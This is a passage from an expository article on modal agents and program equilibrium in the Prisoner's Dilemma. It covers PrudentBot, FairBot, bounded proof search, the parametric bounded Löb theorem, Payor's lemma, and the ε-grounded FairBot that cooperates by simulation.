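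**PB–PB.** We first need PrudentBot's moves against DefectBot. DefectBot passes the second test because it defects against itself, but it fails the first test from world 1 onward. PrudentBot therefore plays the same moves against DefectBot as FairBot does, C at world 0 and D at every later world. So a copy of PrudentBot passes the second test, as FairBot did, and the two cooperate at every world.

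**PB–CB.** CooperateBot passes the first test at every world. The second test requires ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB), which is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there. The implication is false at world 1, where ¬□⊥ is true and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot. World 1 is accessible only from world 2 onward, so PrudentBot cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects at every later world. Stopping at world 1 because the moves match those at world 0 would give the wrong result.

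### Why the second test needs PA+1

If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, the second test would be □¬X(DB), without the exception for world 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so this test would fail at every higher world, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. It would defect against its own copy for the same reason.

This again happens because PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues explain that when proof length is limited, the question becomes how long a proof of that failure must be.

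Using PA+1 for both tests doesn't help, because PrudentBot would then cooperate with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would take PA+2. The second test must use a stronger system than the first. Barasz and colleagues add that it can be much stronger, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe.

The post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether FairBot is the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A commenter answers yes, as long as no box contains another box. With nested boxes there are others, such as the agent defined by X(Z) ↔ □□Z(X). Against DefectBot, this agent plays C at worlds 0 and 1 and D afterwards. PA+1 excludes only world 0, so it cannot prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's second test requires that proof, so PrudentBot defects against the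 agent. If the test used PA+2 instead, the two would cooperate.

### Should an agent defect against CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues caution against thinking that FairBot is right to cooperate with CooperateBot because CooperateBot trusts it unconditionally. They say it is too tempting to anthropomorphize the opponent, and they give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than go out and infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus is playing CooperateBot because it almost certainly won't mutate in this way. Cooperating with the virus would mean going out and infecting your friends, which few people would do in return.

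Barasz and colleagues accept that the example supports defection only if the payoffs already include everything the player cares about. If you valued the virus's welfare about as much as your friends' health, the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also say that a virus able to predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly would be worth negotiating with, but it would not be a CooperateBot.

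### Why a third party is necessary

PrudentBot's test against DefectBot looks arbitrary, and it would be neater to judge an opponent only by its move in the present match. Barasz and colleagues proved that this cannot work:

**Theorem.** If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let φ be X's formula. CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates with X if X's cooperation is provable, so X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB)). By assumption PA proves X(FB), so it also proves □X(FB). This makes □X(FB) equivalent to ⊤. Both right-hand sides are then equivalent to φ(⊤), so X makes the same move against both opponents.

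At every world in the chain, FairBot cooperates with such an X, exactly as CooperateBot does. X's formula contains only the opponent's moves against X, which are the same for both bots. FairBot and CooperateBot treat DefectBot differently, but a rank-0 formula cannot express that difference. The assumption that PA proves X's cooperation adds no restriction here, because FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates.

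The discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* includes an attempt to do without DefectBot. The proposed agent cooperates if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate if the agent's cooperation were provable, and would defect if the agent's defection were provable. At world 0 everything is provable, including the agent's defection, but FairBot still cooperates there. The second condition therefore fails at world 0, so the agent defects against FairBot at every higher world. Its proposer came to see the problem as apparently fatal after working through FairBot against DefectBot and finding that the proof of defection needed a consistency assumption. The theorem shows that no other formula about the two players' moves in this one match would have done better.

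### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, but it isn't the best agent against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues note that for any two modal agents that don't always act alike, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, and they consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the opponents one might meet.

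A less contrived obstacle comes from opponents that are slow to cooperate. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define an agent WaitFairBot_K, or WFB_K for short:

WFB_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB_K))

Here □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. On the chain, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 through K. From world K + 1 onward, it cooperates if X cooperates at every earlier world numbered K or higher.

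Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K if K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues left out their proof because of its length, but there is a short one using the chain of worlds. Let X be such an agent, suppose its move against DefectBot is D from world n onward, and take K to be at least n. At world K, X's move depends only on worlds 0 to K − 1, where WaitFairBot_K behaves like DefectBot. X therefore defects at world K, and WaitFairBot_K defects from then on.

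For any K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) can cooperate with WaitFairBot_K. It cooperates at worlds 0 to K + 1 whatever its opponent does, which is long enough for WaitFairBot_K to start cooperating. But the same FairBot fails against a WaitFairBot with a larger K.

### Checks by computer

Every match settles after finitely many worlds, so a computer can work out the result. Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a program that does this, and it confirmed the results in the 2014 paper. Other software deals with provability logic in general. Bilotta, Maggesi and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for the proof assistant HOL Light that either proves a formula in GL or finds a Kripke model in which it fails. FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* is a Lean library on provability logics.

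In 2026 A. M. Berns formalized the modal agents in Lean, in a development called ModalAgents. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own, but note that it treats provability as unbounded, so it contains no proof lengths and no procedure for running the agents.

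## FairBots with a limit on proof length

Against DefectBot, FairBot would search forever, so a real program has to give up at some point. *Bounded FairBot*, or FBₖ, gives up once it has checked every proof of at most k symbols:

```
FBₖ(X):
    if S proves "X(FBₖ) = C" in at most k symbols:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here S is the proof system the players share, either PA or an extension of it. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It always halts, and it is unexploitable for every k if S is sound.

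If k is too small, the program can't find proofs of even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD, the mirror-image program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. Similarly, FBₖ defects against CooperateBot if k is tiny and cooperates once k is large enough.

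It is less clear what two bounded FairBots do against each other. Barasz and colleagues asserted in 2014 that their theorems have bounded versions, but did not work them out. Critch recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people expected bounded agents to cooperate, but none had produced a satisfactory proof. Critch was "a little suspicious", since a proof can be hard to write up because the result is false.

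### Löb's theorem with a limit

The sentence □ₖP means that P has a proof in S of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem becomes false if □ is replaced by □ₖ, so the earlier argument cannot be reused with that substitution. For any fixed k and any sentence P, S proves □ₖP → P. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, S proves P and therefore the implication. If it has none, S can prove that each of the finitely many candidates fails, which refutes □ₖP and so establishes the implication. The hypothesis of the modified theorem therefore holds for every P, and the theorem would imply that S proves every sentence.

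A proof that checks every candidate gets very long as k grows, so Critch (2016) required a single proof of the implication that covers all large k at once. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Critch and colleagues write p(k) for a statement about a number k and set the limit m = f(k), where f is an increasing computable function.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose that f(k) grows faster than log k, and that for some k₁, S proves "for all k > k₁, □ₘp(k) → p(k)". Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves "for all k > k₂, p(k)".

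The growth condition is needed because writing k in binary takes about log k symbols. If the limit were smaller than that, no proof of p(k) could fit within it. S could verify this, so the hypothesis would hold trivially even for a false p(k). This version of the condition also assumes that S can verify a proof in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. If verification takes longer, f has to grow faster.

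For two bounded FairBots, let p(k) be "FBₖ(FBₖ) = C" and let f(k) = k. FBₖ is programmed to cooperate with its copy if it finds a proof of p(k) at most k symbols long, so S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k with one short argument. By the theorem, S proves that FBₖ cooperates with its copy for every k above some k₂. S is sound, so both copies do cooperate.

The theorem's proof is the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem with a count of the symbols added. In outline, for the FairBot case, let n be about (log k)², which is far smaller than k when k is large. Let Lₖ be a sentence for which S proves Lₖ ↔ (□ₙLₖ → p(k)).

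1. Suppose that Lₖ has a proof of at most n symbols. By checking it, S gets a longer proof of the sentence □ₙLₖ. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of p(k).
2. The length of this proof of p(k) depends on n and log k, so for large k it is below k. FBₖ would find it and cooperate. Therefore □ₙLₖ → p(k) holds, which is what Lₖ says.
3. Steps 1 and 2 amount to one proof of Lₖ for all large k. Applying it to a particular k means writing out k, which adds only about log k symbols. So for large k, Lₖ has a proof of at most n symbols.
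4. By step 2, p(k) follows.

Critch proved a similar result for agents that are written differently. As Critch and colleagues summarize it, FBₖ cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with agents whose own cooperation is easy to verify. They also consider a randomized version, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q = 0.9.

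### How large must k be?

Critch's theorem shows that two bounded FairBots cooperate when k is large enough, but nobody has computed how large k must be. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. According to Levine, a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the existence result into an estimate of how long a proof the agents must be able to search for. As a more modest start, Levine suggests programming the search in a weak proof system for two particular agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

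Levine asks for two steps towards an explicit threshold for FBₖ. The first is to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, for a specific proof system and encoding. The second is to use "the repaired cooperation argument". Levine defines neither phrase. "Internal domination" probably means that the inequalities between lengths in steps 2 and 3 above must be provable in S, not merely true. It is unclear what needed repair in the earlier argument.

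Duclaux and colleagues have since proved in Lean that FBₖ cooperates with its copy for all sufficiently large k, but they did not compute the threshold either. Critch and colleagues had left S unspecified and assumed that it could verify proofs with verifications proportional to them in length. Duclaux and colleagues used a specific S, PA with two constants for the moves, and measured proof length in symbols. They proved that the length of a verification in this S is at most a degree-16 polynomial in the length of the proof being verified. This step takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their formalization. The weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires S to verify very short proofs, such as the one of length n above.

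It would give a poor threshold, though. Even if the proof had only log k symbols and we ignored all constants, the bound would be (log₂ k)¹⁶, which stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸. The true threshold could be far lower.

The length of the proof also matters because a naive search takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a bounded FairBot with a sensible search strategy could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, and pose this as an open problem.

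### Payor's lemma

A different criterion for cooperation makes the proof shorter. This shorter proof uses a lemma by James Payor, which Critch presented in the post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The lemma concerns provability with no limit on proof length.

**Payor's lemma.** If S ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then S ⊢ x.

| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | tautology |
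| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | derivability conditions 1 and 2, line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | condition 1, line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no specially constructed sentence L, and it does not use condition 3, □P → □□P.

To apply the lemma to a group, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Then □(□x → x) → x holds, and by the lemma everyone cooperates. Critch estimates that the whole argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

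At least when proofs can have any length, the new criterion produces no new agent. Line 2 above gives □x → □(□x → x), and Löb's axiom is the converse, so the two boxed statements are equivalent in GL. A member of the group therefore cooperates exactly when it is provable that everyone does. With two players whose moves are A and B, the first player's rule is A ↔ □(A ∧ B). FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, satisfies this equation because □(□B ∧ B) is equivalent to □B. GL allows only one solution, so the first player is a FairBot. *Is there only one FairBot?* makes the same observation about Payor's cooperation condition.

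The equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, so it may fail where that theorem does. *Comparing Payor & Löb* considers replacing provability with high probability. Löb's theorem has no sensible counterpart there, since someone can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate while thinking x unlikely. The post suggests that Payor's lemma may adapt better, but does not give a decision procedure. A version of the lemma with limits on proof length is also unfinished. A comment under Critch's post proposes one with "short", "medium" and "long" proofs, but does not include the calculations.

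### FairBot against its mirror image

The proof by Duclaux and colleagues that FBₖ defects against CUPOD(k), while CUPOD(k) cooperates, relies on the symmetry between C and D. Critch and colleagues considered such an argument in 2022 but rejected it, because exchanging the letters in the two programs does not exchange them inside the procedure that checks proofs. For example, if C stands for 0 and D for 1, the two behave differently in arithmetic. If there is a proof that a program returns 0, there may not be an equally long proof that the program with C and D exchanged returns 1, so one search might succeed while the other reaches the length limit.

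The system of Duclaux and colleagues avoids this difficulty because its axioms do not specify which move is 0 and which is 1. They state the axiom about the moves in both orders, so swapping the constants turns an axiom into an axiom without extra steps.

Another problem is that the sentences in these proofs have to refer to programs. A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by its code number, which doesn't change when the constants for C and D are exchanged, so the new sentence would still refer to FBₖ when it should refer to CUPOD(k). Duclaux and colleagues therefore give a program and its mirror image a common base number, the smaller of their two codes, and add an instruction that uses the constants to indicate which one is meant. Exchanging the constants then changes a reference to FBₖ into a reference to CUPOD(k).

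The result applies to this symmetric system but does not determine the outcome of the match for a proof system in which C and D are fixed numbers.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an example from the 2022 paper. DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects against everyone for large enough k. Critch and colleagues had said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by a few symbols into a proof of the conditional, because the conditional is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate. If DIMCID can prove the conditional, it defects, so by bounded Löb's theorem it defects whatever the opponent does.

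### Proving that a search fails

In all these applications of Löb's theorem, a program acts because a proof exists. Matches are harder to settle when one program must prove that another program's search finds no proof.

S can always prove that a particular search fails by going through every candidate, but this proof may be much longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues show with the following program that S cannot always do it within k symbols:

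```
AntiBot(X):
    if S proves "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D" in at most k symbols:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot cooperates with its copy, although S has proved that it defects. This is impossible if S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D" is true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. There is also no short proof that the search fails, because it would provide such a proof of the sentence.

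This affects FBₖ when it meets CupodTrollBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FBₖ is not CUPOD(k), so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. FBₖ also cooperates only if it can prove this in at most k symbols, which requires proving that a search of length k fails. Otherwise, FBₖ defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

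Whether such a proof fits is connected to how briefly S can prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. If S had such a proof, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that FBₖ is CUPOD(k), since a contradiction implies everything. So a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails also shows that S has no contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each particular n, and results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák show that the proof must have at least nᶜ symbols for some fixed c > 0. Duclaux and colleagues call the question of whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols the *bounded consistency problem*, and as far as they know it is open.

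They examined 12 programs, which make 78 pairs if each program also plays a copy of itself. They settled 69 of these matches and showed that the other 9 depend on questions of this kind.

PrudentBot has the same problem with its second test, the one about DefectBot. The unbounded version uses PA+1 for that test. Duclaux and colleagues studied a bounded version that uses S and the same limit k for both tests. For large k, this version cooperates with FBₖ and with its own copy if the necessary proofs fit within the limit. Otherwise, both players defect in each match.

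So the 2014 assertion about bounded versions needs some care. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish bounded versions of all the modal agents. A natural repair for PrudentBot would be to give its second test a much larger limit, large enough to check every proof of at most k symbols. That should restore cooperation with FBₖ, but the search would be enormous.

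### Opponents that are hard to reason about

Even a high limit may not help much against a complicated opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) object in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of, for example, a large neural network. A network's calculation is finite, so in principle a proof could follow it one operation at a time, but the proof would be at least as long as the calculation. If the network's decision depended on what FairBot does, the proof would also have to deal with FairBot's search.

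Critch and colleagues see some merit in this strictness. Because FBₖ does not cooperate with opponents made of "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse, programmers have a reason to write agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. That incentive works only if they can write such agents. If two opaque programs each need a proof of the other's cooperation before cooperating, and neither can find one, they get 1 each.

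Simulation avoids the need for a proof, because a program can run an opponent that it does not understand. Caspar Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* makes sure that the simulations come to an end:

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.05, it contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate with certainty.

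The program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulation-based ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. In their match, let F be "FairBot cooperates" and G be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates".

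1. □G → F, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of G.
2. F → G, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates, so both programs cooperate. To express G in arithmetic, Oesterheld treats the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. The proof then only has to consider the strings that make the program cooperate outright and those that make it simulate its opponent.

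Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length. Lines 1 to 3 have the same form for FBₖ, with □ₖ in place of □, so Critch's theorem should give cooperation for large k here too. But the simulation would take a lot of computation, since the ε-grounded program would usually have to run FBₖ's whole proof search.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's adjusted version requires proof only that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two bots then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

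Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, then each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some initial numbers removed, so it runs fewer levels. These programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the payoff the others could hold that player to. They also proved that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can support the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.
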